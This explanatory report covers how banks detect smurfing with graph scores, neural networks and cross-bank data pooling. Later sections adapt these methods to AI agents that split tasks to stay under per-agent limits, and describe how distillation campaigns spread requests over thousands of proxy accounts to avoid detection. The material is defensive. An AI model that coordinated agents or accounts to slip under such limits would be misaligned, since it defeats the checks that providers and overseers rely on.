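When a bank fails to report a suspicious customer, a crime may continue longer. In 2011, U.S. Bank closed several sham accounts belonging to Scott Tucker, who ran an illegal lending business, but it did not file a report and left other accounts open. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, more than $176 million from the business then flowed into the bank.

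Banks' compliance spending gives a rough idea of what it costs to review false alarms. The banks in the Bank Policy Institute survey employed more than 14,000 people in anti-laundering compliance and spent about $2.4 billion on it. That is about $150 per alert, though the money also paid for other work, such as filing reports on cash transactions.

Innocent customers may lose their accounts. FFIEC tells banks to set criteria for closing an account after repeated reports. The police can ask a bank to keep an account open, but the bank decides. Because reports are secret, Nina could lose her business account after two busy seasons without learning why or getting a chance to show the bank her invoices. At the survey's median rate, a bank that closed an account after every report would close 24 accounts for each one that the police asked about. Some of those 24 customers might be criminals, but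 the bank would not know which.

The secrecy also makes it hard to count wrongful closures. A rule FinCEN proposed in April 2026 aims to reduce such closures, according to PolicyRisk, which summarises proposed regulations. Under related proposals, supervisors would focus on "significant or systemic" failures by banks, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026). This could reduce defensive filing, since a bank would have less to fear from missing a single case.

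Cash reports may be useful even if nobody opens them. Officials told GAO that criminals change their behaviour to avoid the reports, which makes the criminals easier to catch in other ways. For example, banks reported more than 900,000 instances of suspected structuring in each fiscal year from 2019 to 2023. Counting how often agencies open cash reports would miss this benefit. But the benefit may not require a threshold as low as $10,000. Adjusted for inflation since 1972, the threshold would have been about $72,880 in 2023, and banks would have filed at least 90% fewer reports.

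A higher threshold would also remove reports that investigators use. The IRS says the median amount in the cash reports used in its criminal investigations was between $12,000 and $12,543, so a $30,000 threshold would have eliminated more than half of them. But most cash reports are for amounts near the current threshold, so the low median doesn't mean that small transactions are especially informative. An earlier GAO report, from 2020, cites an estimate that a $20,000 threshold would have cut the number of cash reports by 65%.

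Old reports sometimes become useful when police later investigate someone named in them, but this seems uncommon. Agencies used FinCEN's portal to open 5.7% of cash reports within three years of filing and 6.6% within five. For reports filed in 2014, the share was still only 7.6% after nine years.

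## Finding smurfs in a payment graph

Network analytics examines the pattern of connections between accounts, so it can detect a group whose members all look normal individually, such as the three smurfs who made one deposit each. *The Shape of Deceit* (2025) contrasts two accounts. The first stands out because many payments pass through it, but it belongs to no scheme. The second is part of a laundering chain, though it looks ordinary. A monitor that checks one account at a time is likely to flag the first and miss the second.

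Banks usually store payments in a table with one row per payment. To turn the table into a graph, software draws a point for each account and an arrow from sender to receiver for each payment. *Realistic Synthetic Financial Transactions for Anti-Money Laundering Models* (Altman, Blanuša and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with eight payments among five accounts. In May, account A pays C $1,400. In June, C pays D 1,200 Swiss francs, and in July, D pays A $1,100. Other payments separate these rows in the table, but in the graph the three arrows form a loop that brings money back to A.

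Smurfing typically produces one of two shapes:

- **Scatter-gather:** one source pays several intermediaries, who all pay the same destination.
- **Gather-scatter:** several accounts pay one collecting account, which then pays several others.

If Victor had sent the $15,000 to the four helpers by bank transfer and they had all paid it into one account, the payments would form a scatter-gather pattern with four intermediaries. A cash handover adds no arrow to the graph, so when Victor gives the helpers banknotes, the bank can see only the second half of the pattern, their payments into the account.

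### Scoring an account by hand

GARG-AML, a method that Deprez, Baesens and colleagues (2025), in *GARG-AML Against Smurfing*, introduced, gives each account a score between −1 and 1. A high score means that the links around the account resemble smurfing. The basic version ignores the direction, size and timing of payments, and needs no examples of known launderers. It works as follows:

1. List the account's direct counterparties. Let *n* be their number.
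2. List the accounts exactly two steps away, which deal with those counterparties but not with the account itself. Let *k* be their number.
3. Count the links between the two lists, *B*, and divide by the *nk* links that are possible.
4. Count the links inside each list, add them to get *W*, and divide by the number possible.
5. Subtract the second share from the first.

Written out,

score = *B* / (*nk*) − *W* / [*n*(*n* − 1)/2 + *k*(*k* − 1)/2].

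Deprez and colleagues calculate the same shares from blocks of a matrix. In a pure scatter-gather pattern, every smurf deals with the destination, so the first share is 1. The smurfs do not pay each other, so the second is 0.

Suppose a source pays five smurfs, who all pay one destination. The source has five direct counterparties (*n* = 5) and one account two steps away (*k* = 1). All five possible links between the smurfs and the destination exist, and none of the ten possible links among the smurfs do, so the score is 5/5 − 0/10 = 1. If two of the smurfs also paid each other, the score would fall to 0.9.

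| Account scored | *n* | *k* | Links between lists | Links inside lists | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source with five smurfs and one destination | 5 | 1 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 10 | 1.00 |
| The same source, if each smurf also pays a different shop | 5 | 6 | 10 of 30 | 0 of 25 | 0.33 |
| Ordinary account in a random network | 3 | 6 | 6 of 18 | 7 of 18 | −0.06 |
| Worker who deals only with an employer of 40 people | 1 | 39 | 39 of 39 | 0 of 741 | 1.00 |

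The ordinary account, an example from Deprez and colleagues, has counterparties that deal with each other about as often as with accounts further away, so the two shares nearly cancel out.

The second and fourth rows show two weaknesses. Smurfs who also use their accounts for everyday shopping lower the score of the whole scheme. And an innocent worker gets the maximum score, because the formula does not ask how many intermediaries there are. (The example assumes that the employer pays only its staff and that they do not pay each other.)

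To reduce such errors, Deprez and colleagues also trained decision trees, which are sets of if-then rules learned from labelled examples. The trees use the scores of an account and its neighbours, and the number of links each neighbour has. Training this version requires examples of known launderers.

Money in a smurfing scheme flows one way, so they also tried a version of the score that accounts for direction, but it usually did worse. It works from the source's position, but a smurf in a perfect three-smurf pattern scores at most 0.18, and smurfs are usually most of the accounts in a scheme.

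### Why researchers simulate the money

Banks rarely share payment data, for legal, privacy and commercial reasons. Even a bank that tests a method on its own records has poor labels, because any laundering it never detected counts as legitimate. A method that found this laundering would appear to be raising false alarms.

Altman and colleagues therefore built AMLworld, a simulator in which people and companies pay salaries, pensions and suppliers through many banks. Some of these people and companies earn money from crimes such as smuggling and extortion, then launder it. The simulator tracks this money through every later payment. If A pays B $100 of criminal money and B passes $50 of it to C, both payments count as laundering. The simulated criminals use eight patterns, including the two smurfing shapes and the loop, but they also launder money in less structured ways, such as by paying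 employees.

Researchers have used two of the six public data sets to test GARG-AML. HI-Small has 5.1 million payments among 515,000 accounts, and about one payment in 980 is laundering. LI-Large has 176 million payments among 2.1 million accounts, and one in 1,750 is laundering. About four fifths of the laundering payments in LI-Large belong to none of the eight patterns, and only about 8% belong to a smurfing shape, so even a perfect smurfing detector would miss most of the laundering in that data set.

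Altman and colleagues compared the simulated dataset LI-Large with an earlier study of 180 million payments at a large Italian bank. Smurfing patterns accounted for about one payment in 21,000 in both. The match is limited evidence that the simulation is realistic, because the bank study could count only the patterns it found. If it missed half of them, the real rate is twice the simulated one.

### How well the score worked

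Deprez and colleagues first tested GARG-AML on 66 random networks of about 100, 10,000 or 100,000 accounts, to which they added smurfing patterns with two to ten smurfs each. They compared it with two earlier methods, FlowScope and AutoAudit. FlowScope looks for groups of accounts that money passes through without staying, and AutoAudit rearranges the table of links to expose dense blocks.

On average, 54% of the accounts that scored above 0.5 were part of a smurfing pattern, compared with 42% of those flagged by FlowScope and 22% of those flagged by AutoAudit. With the undirected decision tree, the figure was 94%. The smallest networks, a third of the total, inflate these averages because 40% to 74% of their accounts were involved in smurfing, compared with about 0.1% in the largest networks.

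A fairer measure is AUC-ROC, the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen smurfing account above a randomly chosen innocent one. Guessing gives 50%. The basic score reached 88% when the smurfing pattern had no links to the rest of the network, and 76% when new smurfs connected two existing accounts. When the smurfs were existing accounts with other counterparties, it fell to 41%, while the decision tree reached 74%.

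The AMLworld data labels payments rather than accounts, so Deprez and colleagues had to decide which accounts to count as launderers. In one version, they counted an account if more than 10% of its payments were laundering. They also included GraphSAGE, a graph neural network that learns from labelled accounts, for comparison. The table shows how many of each method's 1,000 top-ranked accounts were launderers.

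| Method | HI-Small, all laundering | HI-Small, scatter-gather | LI-Large, scatter-gather |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts to find | About 2,290 | About 185 | About 310 |
| Basic GARG-AML score | 16 | 1 | 0 |
| GARG-AML with a decision tree | 163 | 122 | 5 |
| GraphSAGE, links only | 40 | 21 | 0 |
| GraphSAGE, with amounts and other payment data | 717 | 153 | 190 |

The basic score was almost useless for choosing which accounts to review. On HI-Small, about 0.6% of its alerts above the 0.5 threshold were correct, compared with 0.4% for accounts flagged at random. The decision tree found about two thirds of the scatter-gather accounts in HI-Small. Its average precision there across all thresholds was 32%, higher than GraphSAGE's 26%. But it failed on LI-Large, where laundering is rarer and the data resemble real payments more closely.

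GraphSAGE did much better with information about payments as well as links. GARG-AML leaves out the payment amounts, which probably contain much of the evidence.

The basic score did well in one situation, when only accounts whose payments were more than 90% laundering counted. Its AUC-ROC on LI-Large was then 91%, compared with 80% for GraphSAGE with payment data. So few accounts met this standard that GraphSAGE had little to learn from, but the small number also makes the result uncertain.

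GARG-AML is practical to run on large networks because it scores each account separately, so many processors can share the work. FlowScope was faster, but its rankings of the AMLworld accounts were no better than guessing. AutoAudit exceeded a 16-hour limit on some networks of 10,000 accounts and ran out of its 200 GB of memory on anything larger.

Large companies cause a problem for any method of this kind, because all customers who pay the same electricity company are two steps from each other. To keep the lists short, Deprez and colleagues split the graph into tightly connected communities and deleted the links between those communities. In HI-Small, this removed a third of the laundering links, including 57% of those in gather-scatter patterns but only 4% of those in scatter-gather patterns. Deleting the ten busiest accounts instead removed 11% of the laundering links and none from the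 smurfing patterns.

### Graph neural networks

A graph neural network learns what laundering looks like instead of starting with a fixed shape. It begins with a list of numbers describing each account, such as how many payments the account made. In each round, the network updates every account's numbers by combining them with its neighbours' numbers, so after two rounds they reflect accounts up to two steps away. The network then converts each account's final numbers into a probability of laundering. Training adjusts these calculations until the probabilities fit the labelled examples.

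Accuracy on AMLworld has improved quickly. Researchers usually report the F1 score, which is high only when a method has both high precision and high recall (the share of laundering it catches). On HI-Small, the simplest neural network that Altman and colleagues tested scored 29%. A more conventional model scored 63% when software first counted patterns such as loops for it. *BlazingAML* (2026) also combines pattern counts with a conventional model. *SALT-GNN* (Losavio, Sovrano and colleagues, 2026) reached 72% with a neural network.

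*Explainable and Trustworthy AI for Anti-Money Laundering* (Shahbazi, Sasani and colleagues, 2026) reports 64% precision and 70% recall for its best network on HI-Small. A conventional model given the same information about each payment and its two accounts, but none about the wider graph, had 46% precision and 36% recall. The network's figures imply about 830 false alerts among 1.24 million innocent payments, a false-positive rate of 0.07%.

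The networks do worse on payments to busy accounts than these averages suggest. In tests by Losavio and colleagues, one standard network had an F1 score of 68% for payments to accounts with one to four incoming payments, but 52% for accounts with 50 to 99. A few suspicious payments are hard to notice among many normal ones. This weakness matters because the collecting account in a gather-scatter pattern is likely to be busy. The new design reduced the gap, scoring 80% for the quiet accounts and 74% for the busy ones.

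Neural networks are also hard to interpret. An analyst can check a GARG-AML score by looking at the links, for example by confirming that all five counterparties deal with one other account and none with each other. For a neural network, separate software has to estimate which payments influenced the result. Shahbazi and colleagues tested whether the payments highlighted by such software belonged to the same laundering scheme as the payment being explained. For scatter-gather patterns, about a third did. The test used only five payments per pattern, but it suggests that an analyst would spend much of their time on unrelated payments.

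It is less clear which approach copes better when launderers adapt. *TransXion* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) used software that altered the laundering in an AMLworld data set in response to a monitor's scores. One neural network's F1 score fell from 64% to 50%. When the software instead learned from a monitor of a different type, the same network's score fell to 48%, so keeping a detector's details secret would give limited protection. *TransXion* did not test GARG-AML, but GARG-AML's poor results with smurfs who had other counterparties suggest that it is at least as fragile. But an operator could write a formula for a new shape without waiting for labelled cases, which a neural network would usually need.

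A network trained on one population can fail on another. Altman and colleagues trained a network on data with frequent laundering and tested it on data sets where laundering was rarer. It scored 37% on one of them, better than the 28% scored by a network trained on that data set. It scored 0% on another until they trained it further.

Results on simulated data may depend more on the simulator than on the method. Chen and colleagues tested one network design on four simulators. Its F1 score was 98% on SAML-D, about 70% on both AMLworld and an older IBM simulator, and 47% on their own simulator, which avoids fixed laundering patterns. These scores don't measure how many real launderers the network would catch. They are more useful for comparing methods on the same data.

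*Scalable Graph Learning for Anti-Money Laundering* (2018) provides one of the few figures from real accounts. It reports that graph analysis by experts reduced false positives by 20% to 30% in private bank data. In the hypothetical population of 100,000 agents, a 25% reduction would cut false alerts from 999 to about 750 and raise precision from 8% to 11%.

### Innocent payments with the same shape

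Many ordinary businesses exist to collect money from some people and pay it to others.

| Innocent activity | Pattern | Information that would help explain it |
|---|---|---|
| A marketplace collects from buyers and pays sellers | Gather-scatter | Orders that match the payments |
| A property manager collects rent and pays the owners | Gather-scatter | Leases, and similar amounts each month |
| An employer pays staff who rent from the same landlord | Scatter-gather | Payroll records, and wages that staff also spend elsewhere |
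| A family sends money to relatives who share a funeral bill | Scatter-gather | One invoice, and no repetition |

The payroll example can produce the same score as smurfing. If an employer pays five people who all rent from one landlord and each use a different shop, the employer scores 0.33, the same as the source whose smurfs use different shops. No threshold on the score can separate the two cases, because their graphs are identical. The amounts might separate them, since smurfs usually pass on nearly everything they receive, while tenants keep most of their wages for other things.

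Timing also helps, but some innocent people move money quickly. *Tide* (2026), a data generator, adds legitimate payments that resemble laundering. These include bursts of 5 to 15 payments within minutes and money that leaves an account soon after it arrives, for example to cover an emergency expense. Without such cases, a detector could learn to flag all fast payments and still score well.

A bank could easily remove many false alarms by exempting known marketplaces and employers. But like the restaurant's cash profile, an exemption would also protect a launderer who owned one of these businesses.

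### From payments to agents

The same methods could apply to AI agents. Deprez and colleagues suggest adapting theirs to attacks in which many computers flood one target with requests. Applying the methods to limits on agents requires a few changes to what the points and arrows represent.

| Payment graph | Agent graph |
|---|---|
| Account | An agent, or a principal with all its agents |
| Payment | A delegated task, a purchase or the use of a shared resource |
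| Source | The principal or coordinating agent that divides the work |
| Smurf | An agent that does one part within its own limit |
| Destination | The shop, server or file that all the parts reach |
| Amount | Dollars, requests or computing time that count towards a limit |

*Scalable Graph Learning for Anti-Money Laundering* notes that one point in the graph can stand for a group of accounts. If a platform knows that 50 agents share a principal, it can merge them into one point and add up their spending without looking for shapes. The graph is useful when the agents appear to belong to different principals.

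Scatter-gather is even less suspicious among agents than among bank accounts, because it is a standard way to divide work. A coordinating agent that sends five others to search the same database would score 1. The platform should treat the shape as a reason to add up the group's activity, and raise an alert only if the total is too high. If the cap is $100 a day and five agents with tasks from one coordinator each spend $90 at the same shop, their total is $450, well over the cap. If each spends $12, the total is $60 and nobody needs to review it.

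Links from a common source to the agents help to distinguish coordination from coincidence. If 50 independent agents buy the same discounted product, their payments all go to one shop, but no common source delegated the purchases. If a coordinator told them to buy it, the graph also contains 50 delegations from the coordinator. The platform can tell these cases apart only if it records who started or instructed each agent, which a payment log alone would not show.

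For each action, the platform would have to log:

- the time, and an identifier for the agent and its current run that it never reuses
- the person or agent that started the run or delegated the task
- the principal and the account that pays
- the shop, server, file or other resource involved
- the amount used, in the same units as the limit, and the limit that applied
- whether the action succeeded or the platform refused it

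The platform should also record when agents read and write shared files, because one agent can leave instructions for another in a file without sending a message. It can build the graph without the contents of messages, which limits the intrusion on users' privacy. But it should keep the records for longer than the period the limit covers, or it will miss a group that spreads its activity over several days.

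Popular services would cause the same trouble as electricity companies. If 10,000 agents use one search engine, they are all within two steps of each other in the graph. Deleting the search engine would make the calculation manageable, but it would also hide a group that was overusing it. A better option is to leave the search engine out when looking for groups and put it back when adding up what each group used.

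A new platform would have few confirmed cases of evasion, so it could not train a neural network on real examples at first. It could start by checking for simple shapes and totals in its graph. That graph would also cover only activity on the platform. If a coordinator on one service directs agents on two others, each service's graph may show only a few agents that stay within their limits.

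## Pooling payment data across banks

A group can also hide by spreading its accounts over several banks. Suppose Victor sends $8,000 from an account at Bank A to each of four helpers, who use Banks B, C, D and E. Each helper keeps $200 and forwards the rest to an account at Bank F held by a company that Victor controls. The payments form a scatter-gather pattern, but each bank's records contain only the payments that its own customers make or receive.

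| Bank | What it can see | A possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A | A customer pays $8,000 to each of four outside accounts | The customer is paying four builders |
| B, C, D and E | A customer receives $8,000 and sends $7,800 | The customer sold one car and bought another |
| F | A company receives $7,800 from each of four outside accounts | The company has four clients |

If the banks combined their records, they would see that the four accounts Victor paid were the same four that paid the company. A single bank would see the whole pattern only if it held both Victor's account and the company's, or all four helpers' accounts, and Victor can easily avoid both situations.

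A joint monitor has to match an account across two banks' records, but it can do this without the account holder's identity. Banks can replace each account number with a code, as long as they all use the same code for the same account.

### Project Aurora

*Project Aurora* (2023), from the Bank for International Settlements' Innovation Hub, tested how much banks could gain from pooling payment data. It simulated two months of payments among 155,250 people and businesses in six countries, with accounts at 29 financial institutions. The simulation included smurfing and more complex schemes in which money passed through several layers of accounts and helpers kept a small share at each layer.

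The researchers compared three views of this data. In the siloed view, each institution saw only its own payments. The national view covered all payments in one country, and the cross-border view covered all payments in the data. In each view, they tested four machine-learning methods and a set of fixed rules similar to those many banks use.

They then tested four ways for institutions to work together while protecting customers' privacy. The table gives the results for the best model in each arrangement and for institutions working alone.

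| Arrangement | Launderers found | False positives, compared with the first row |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules, each institution alone | At most 25% | – |
| Machine learning, each institution alone | More than twice as many | About 40% fewer |
| Institutions train a shared model but keep their payments private | Slightly under 70% | 40% fewer |
| Each country pools its payments | About 60% | Almost 80% fewer |
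| Each country pools its payments, and countries train a shared model | About 70% | Over 75% fewer |
| All countries pool their payments | About 75% | 80% fewer |

The project's headline result is that joint analysis can find up to three times as many launderers with up to 80% fewer false positives. Both figures compare the last row with the first, so they combine the benefits of better software and pooled data. Machine learning within each institution already finds more than half of the launderers. Pooling raises the share to 75%, which is at most 1.5 times as many.

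Pooling does more to reduce false alarms. For every 100 that the fixed rules produce, about 60 remain when each institution uses machine learning. Pooling payments across all countries cuts that number by about two thirds, to 20.

The BIS Innovation Hub did not report an alert threshold or the number of accounts flagged with these results, so it is hard to tell how useful the alerts would be. Suppose the fixed rules found 25 of 100 launderers and raised 1,000 false alarms. A method that found 75 with 200 false alarms would raise precision from 2% to 27%. But if the rules had raised 10,000 false alarms and the new method cut them by the same 80%, precision would rise from 0.2% to only 4%.

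The simulation also made the task easier in some ways. Every institution recorded complete data in the same format, no scheme lasted more than 14 days, and launderers did not change their methods in response to the monitor. In July 2025, the BIS Innovation Hub announced a second phase that would include tests in real settings.

### Analysing payments without revealing them

The researchers combined three privacy techniques. One was homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. They first tried to encrypt all the payment data this way, but the result was too large to process, even with up to 70 GB of memory, so they encrypted only identifying details, such as account numbers.

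They protected the other details with local differential privacy, in which each institution adds random noise to its data before sharing it. For example, an amount of $7,800 might become $7,640. The noise makes it harder to match a payment to a person but leaves patterns across many payments visible.

The third technique, federated learning, leaves payment data at the institution that holds it. Each institution trains a copy of a model on its own data and sends a central server the resulting changes to the model. The server merges the changes and returns an improved model.

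Protecting the data seems to have reduced accuracy only slightly. The best model found about 80% of launderers in unprotected cross-border data and about 75% in protected data. But the protection was incomplete. Anyone with the decryption key could identify customers, someone with outside information might work out whose payments the noise was meant to hide, and an attacker might be able to reconstruct some of the original data from changes to a model.

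Institutions that kept all payments private and only trained a shared model found many launderers, but they had about as many false positives as institutions that used machine learning alone. This may be because each institution still saw only its own payments. Bank F could learn from other banks what suspicious deposits look like, but it would not discover that Victor had paid all four senders.

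### Project Hertha

The BIS Innovation Hub's *Project Hertha*, a 2025 study with the Bank of England, tested a more limited form of sharing. The operator of a national payment system gives each account a risk score, and banks use the scores in their own monitoring. The operator can see payments between all the banks, but only the time, amount, purpose and coded identities of the sender and receiver. Each bank knows much more about its own customers, including their cash transactions.

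The researchers simulated a year of payments, 308 million among 1.8 million accounts at eight banks. About 1% of the accounts took part in 2,000 laundering schemes, which followed ten patterns. The researchers trained the models on seven of these patterns using the first nine months of data, then tested them on the last three months, which included those seven patterns and the other three. Each method flagged the 1% of accounts it ranked as riskiest.

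| Laundering pattern | Found by banks alone | Found by the payment system alone | Found by banks using its scores | Gain for banks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | 52% | 48% | 57% | 9% |
| New | 33% | 31% | 41% | 26% |
| All | 44% | 39% | 49% | 12% |

The gains are relative, and the BIS Innovation Hub probably calculated them before rounding the other figures. Since 1% of accounts were illicit and each method flagged 1%, the share of illicit accounts found roughly equals the precision. If 1,000 of 100,000 accounts belonged to launderers, banks alone would find 440 launderers and raise 560 false alarms. With the scores, they would find 490 and raise 510, which is 12% more launderers but only 9% fewer false alarms.

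The scores helped most with schemes that used many accounts at different banks. For some of these, average precision doubled. They helped less with schemes that used few accounts or mixed bank transfers with cash. Banks did worse if they relied on the scores alone. The best approach was to add the scores to a bank's own model, which could learn from past investigations when the scores were reliable.

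The BIS Innovation Hub describes the overall improvement as "material, but small" and the scores as a supplement to banks' own monitoring. The simulation left out business accounts and international payment systems, and experts designed the laundering schemes. Without confirmed cases to learn from, the payment system found 6% of illicit accounts instead of 39%, so in practice banks would have to keep telling the operator which alerts were correct.

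### Why Hertha found a smaller gain

Aurora and Hertha differ most in their baselines. Aurora's threefold gain is over banks that use fixed rules, while Hertha's 12% gain is over banks that already use machine learning. Compared with machine learning at separate institutions, pooling in Aurora increased detection by up to half, so it still appears more valuable there than in Hertha, though by a smaller margin.

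Several other differences probably explain the rest. Aurora's largest pool gave one model every institution's payments, whereas Hertha gave each bank only a score. Hertha's banks also had more information of their own, so they had less to gain from the score. Aurora's schemes all moved money through networks of accounts, often across borders. Hertha covered one country and included some schemes that a single bank could detect from cash deposits or unusually large payments.

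Together, the two results suggest that the value of pooling data depends on what each bank can already see, though neither is a forecast for real banks. A bank with good software and detailed customer records should not expect to find three times as many launderers by joining a pool. It might still get much better at detecting groups that deliberately spread their accounts over several banks.

### The Dutch joint monitoring company

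Five Dutch banks tried large-scale pooling with real payments. ABN AMRO, ING, Rabobank, Triodos Bank and de Volksbank founded Transaction Monitoring Netherlands (TMNL) in July 2020, according to ACAMS's *Dutch Banks Forge Ahead with Joint Transaction Monitoring* (2020). Computer Weekly's *Dutch banking's transaction monitoring utility gets green light* reports that the five banks together handled 9.8 billion payments a year. TMNL looked for unusual patterns that no single bank could see. It monitored only business customers, and the banks replaced names and account numbers with codes before sending their data.

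AML Intelligence (2023) reported in November 2023 that TMNL, the Dutch banks' anti-money-laundering coalition, was opening to more banks. Eight months later, the banks decided to wind it down. They had concluded that its model was incompatible with the EU's new anti-money-laundering regulation, according to O'Donoghue (2024) in *Shock as Dutch banks' AML coalition, TMNL winds down operations*. The closure is therefore not evidence that joint monitoring failed to find launderers.

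Article 75 of the regulation does let banks and other businesses covered by the rules share some information in partnerships with each other and with public authorities. However, they may share information only about customers who are higher-risk or already under suspicion, according to Bank of Cyprus' *EU Article 75*. TMNL, by contrast, had pooled payments to discover which customers were suspicious.

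This condition excludes many cases where pooling would help most. In the example of Victor's four helpers, all six banks had an innocent explanation for what they saw, so any of them may not have had grounds to start sharing. If each bank independently had a 5% chance of becoming suspicious, there would be a 26% chance that at least one did, but only a 3% chance that two or more did. A partnership would therefore catch far more schemes if one bank's suspicion were enough to let the others check their own records.

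### Singapore's COSMIC platform

Singapore's COSMIC platform also lets a bank share information about a customer only if the customer's profile or behaviour meets defined indicators of suspicion, according to ZDNET's *Banks in Singapore begin sharing data to combat financial crime*. The country's central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), launched the platform in April 2024 with six large commercial banks. At the launch, MAS (2024) said that sharing was voluntary and limited to three risks: the misuse of companies and other legal entities, the misuse of trade finance, and the financing of weapons proliferation.

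The indicators have to be specific enough for banks to apply them consistently. Perera, in *On the Financial Services and Markets (Amendment) Bill*, a speech on the law behind COSMIC, asked for clearer rules on when banks should share information. Perera warned that banks might otherwise overwhelm the authorities with questions about individual transactions.

By August 2026, COSMIC had led banks to file additional suspicious transaction reports and close a "significant number" of accounts, according to Fintech News Singapore. It had also helped banks and MAS identify suspicious networks. These results suggest that the banks use the information, but do not show how often it is correct. MAS plans to add more banks and more types of crime within two years. Singapore Law Watch's *S'pore tough on financial crime but some improvements needed* reports that the Financial Action Task Force, which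 sets international standards against money laundering, had recommended an expansion.

Sharing can make a false alarm more harmful. If Nina's bank wrongly suspects her catering business and closes her account, she can try another bank. If her bank also warns five other banks, she may be unable to open an account at any of them. COSMIC has a partial safeguard. The Edge Singapore reports that banks should not drop a customer solely because of information from the platform, even if the customer is on its watchlist.

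### The privacy dispute in Europe

Supporters of sharing argue that criminals exploit the barriers between banks. Pinsent Masons reports that the Dutch government gave this reason for proposing joint monitoring. Bank of Cyprus calls the limits in Article 75 a political compromise and notes that they restrict sharing to a small percentage of account holders. It acknowledges that the limits make the rules more acceptable to data protection agencies, but questions whether the rules go far enough.

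Critics object to monitoring people whom nobody suspects. Privacy-Web's *Dit betekent nieuwe Europese wet voor vooruitstrevende witwasaanpak Nederlandse banken* argued that TMNL could significantly affect Dutch citizens' privacy, even though it used codes and covered only businesses. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, opposed the broader data-sharing powers proposed in a draft of the regulation. According to Vixio's *'Serious Concerns' About New Money Laundering Regulation, Says EU Data Protection Watchdog*, the board considered the powers disproportionate, partly because no studies had shown they would work.

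Aurora and Hertha only partly answer that objection. Both used simulated data, and neither tested a partnership limited to customers who were already under suspicion. Their results therefore support wide monitoring more directly than the narrower sharing that the EU now allows. They also suggest that privacy and accuracy conflict less than the dispute implies, since coded and noisy data worked almost as well as the original. However, privacy techniques do not resolve whether a bank should analyse an innocent person's payments at all.

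Article 75 will apply from 10 July 2027. The EDPB and the EU's new Anti-Money Laundering Authority are preparing joint guidelines on how partnerships can protect personal data, and plan to consult the public on a draft in the first half of 2027. The authority's chair, Bruna Szego, described fighting financial crime and protecting personal data as complementary priorities, according to GCFFC, a coalition against financial crime. The guidelines will have to specify which customers banks may discuss and how they may use the information they receive.

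### Agents spread over several AI providers

AI companies face a similar problem when a coordinating agent on one service directs agents on two others. If all the agents buy tickets from the same shop, the shop sees purchases from many buyers who seem unrelated.

Pooling data would be harder for AI providers than for banks. When money moves between two banks, both record the payment and can use it to match their records. A request to one AI provider usually leaves no record at another, so providers would have to match something else, such as the payment card behind each account or a task identifier that the coordinator passed to every agent. Sharing the text of requests might reveal more connections, but it could expose private conversations and business secrets.

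AI companies share some indicators of abuse, but this helps only after one of them has noticed something suspicious. A shop or payment company that all the agents use might notice the group sooner. Like the payment system in Hertha, it could send risk scores to the AI companies, although it would see the purchases but not the agents' instructions.

Enforcing an aggregate limit may require less information than detecting money laundering, because the providers need only a total. They could calculate one with secure multi-party computation, which allows several parties to combine their data without revealing it to each other. Aurora did not test this technique, but a simple version works as follows:

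1. One principal's agents make 600 requests through the first provider, 500 through the second and 700 through the third.
2. The first provider adds a secret random number, such as 5,000, to its count and sends 5,600 to the second.
3. The second adds 500 and sends 6,100 to the third, which adds 700 and returns 6,800.
4. The first subtracts 5,000 and announces a total of 1,800.

If the principal's limit is 1,000 requests, the providers now know its agents have exceeded it, but none knows another's count. Two providers could still work together to find the third's count. The providers would first have to link the principal's accounts.

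## How Anthropic traced 24,000 accounts used to copy its models

In distillation, developers train an AI model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. This lets them reproduce much of the stronger model's ability at a much lower cost. AI companies routinely distil their own models into smaller versions. But Anthropic's terms restrict using Claude to build competing models, and the company does not sell access to Claude in China.

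In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It counted over 16 million exchanges, each a request and Claude's answer.

| Company | Exchanges | Approximate share | Main targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | 1% | Reasoning, and grading other models' answers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | 21% | Coding, tool use, operating a computer |
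| MiniMax | Over 13 million | 79% | Coding and tool use |

The companies reached Claude through proxy services, which resell access using accounts they control. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. Anthropic did not say how many of these were among the 24,000.

### Requests per account

The 24,000 accounts had 16 million exchanges, an average of about 670 each. Anthropic did not say how long the campaigns lasted, but over three months this would be about seven exchanges per account each day. A limit low enough to stop that would also stop most ordinary customers.

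Usage per account varied widely around the average. Moonshot used "hundreds" of accounts, so its accounts averaged at least 3,400 exchanges each. The proxy services also replaced accounts that Anthropic banned, so some accounts may have been used heavily for only a few days.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, gives enough detail about four later campaigns to calculate daily averages.

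| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Period | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, at its peak | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | 1 day | About 860 |
| Zhipu (also called Z.ai) | 770,609 | 273 | 10 days | About 280 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | 20 days | About 13 |
| Moonshot, forwarding its customers' requests | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 days | About 6 |

A limit of 500 exchanges a day per account would have restricted only Alibaba, which could have kept up its peak rate with 6,000 accounts, not many more than it had. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 Alibaba accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool.

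### Signals that linked the accounts

Each request could look ordinary on its own. For example, one typical prompt asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning, as many customers might. Anthropic became suspicious when variations of such a prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts. It combined this pattern with several other kinds of evidence.

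| Type of signal | What Anthropic observed | How other customers' traffic weakens it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Shared payment methods, and data attached to requests that matched the public profiles of Moonshot staff | The payment details may belong to the proxy service, which pays for all its customers |
| Infrastructure | Related IP addresses and other signs of shared equipment | Unrelated customers' requests come from the same addresses |
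| Timing | Synchronised traffic across DeepSeek's accounts | Customers send requests at irregular times, which obscures the common schedule |
| Content | Repetitive prompts aimed at a few skills | The repetitive prompts become a small share of each account's requests |

The proxy network with more than 20,000 accounts mixed distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers. Suppose a distiller sends 100 similar prompts a day through one account, and they are all of its traffic. If a proxy service spreads them over ten accounts and adds 90 customer requests a day to each, the similar prompts make up only 10% of each account's traffic.

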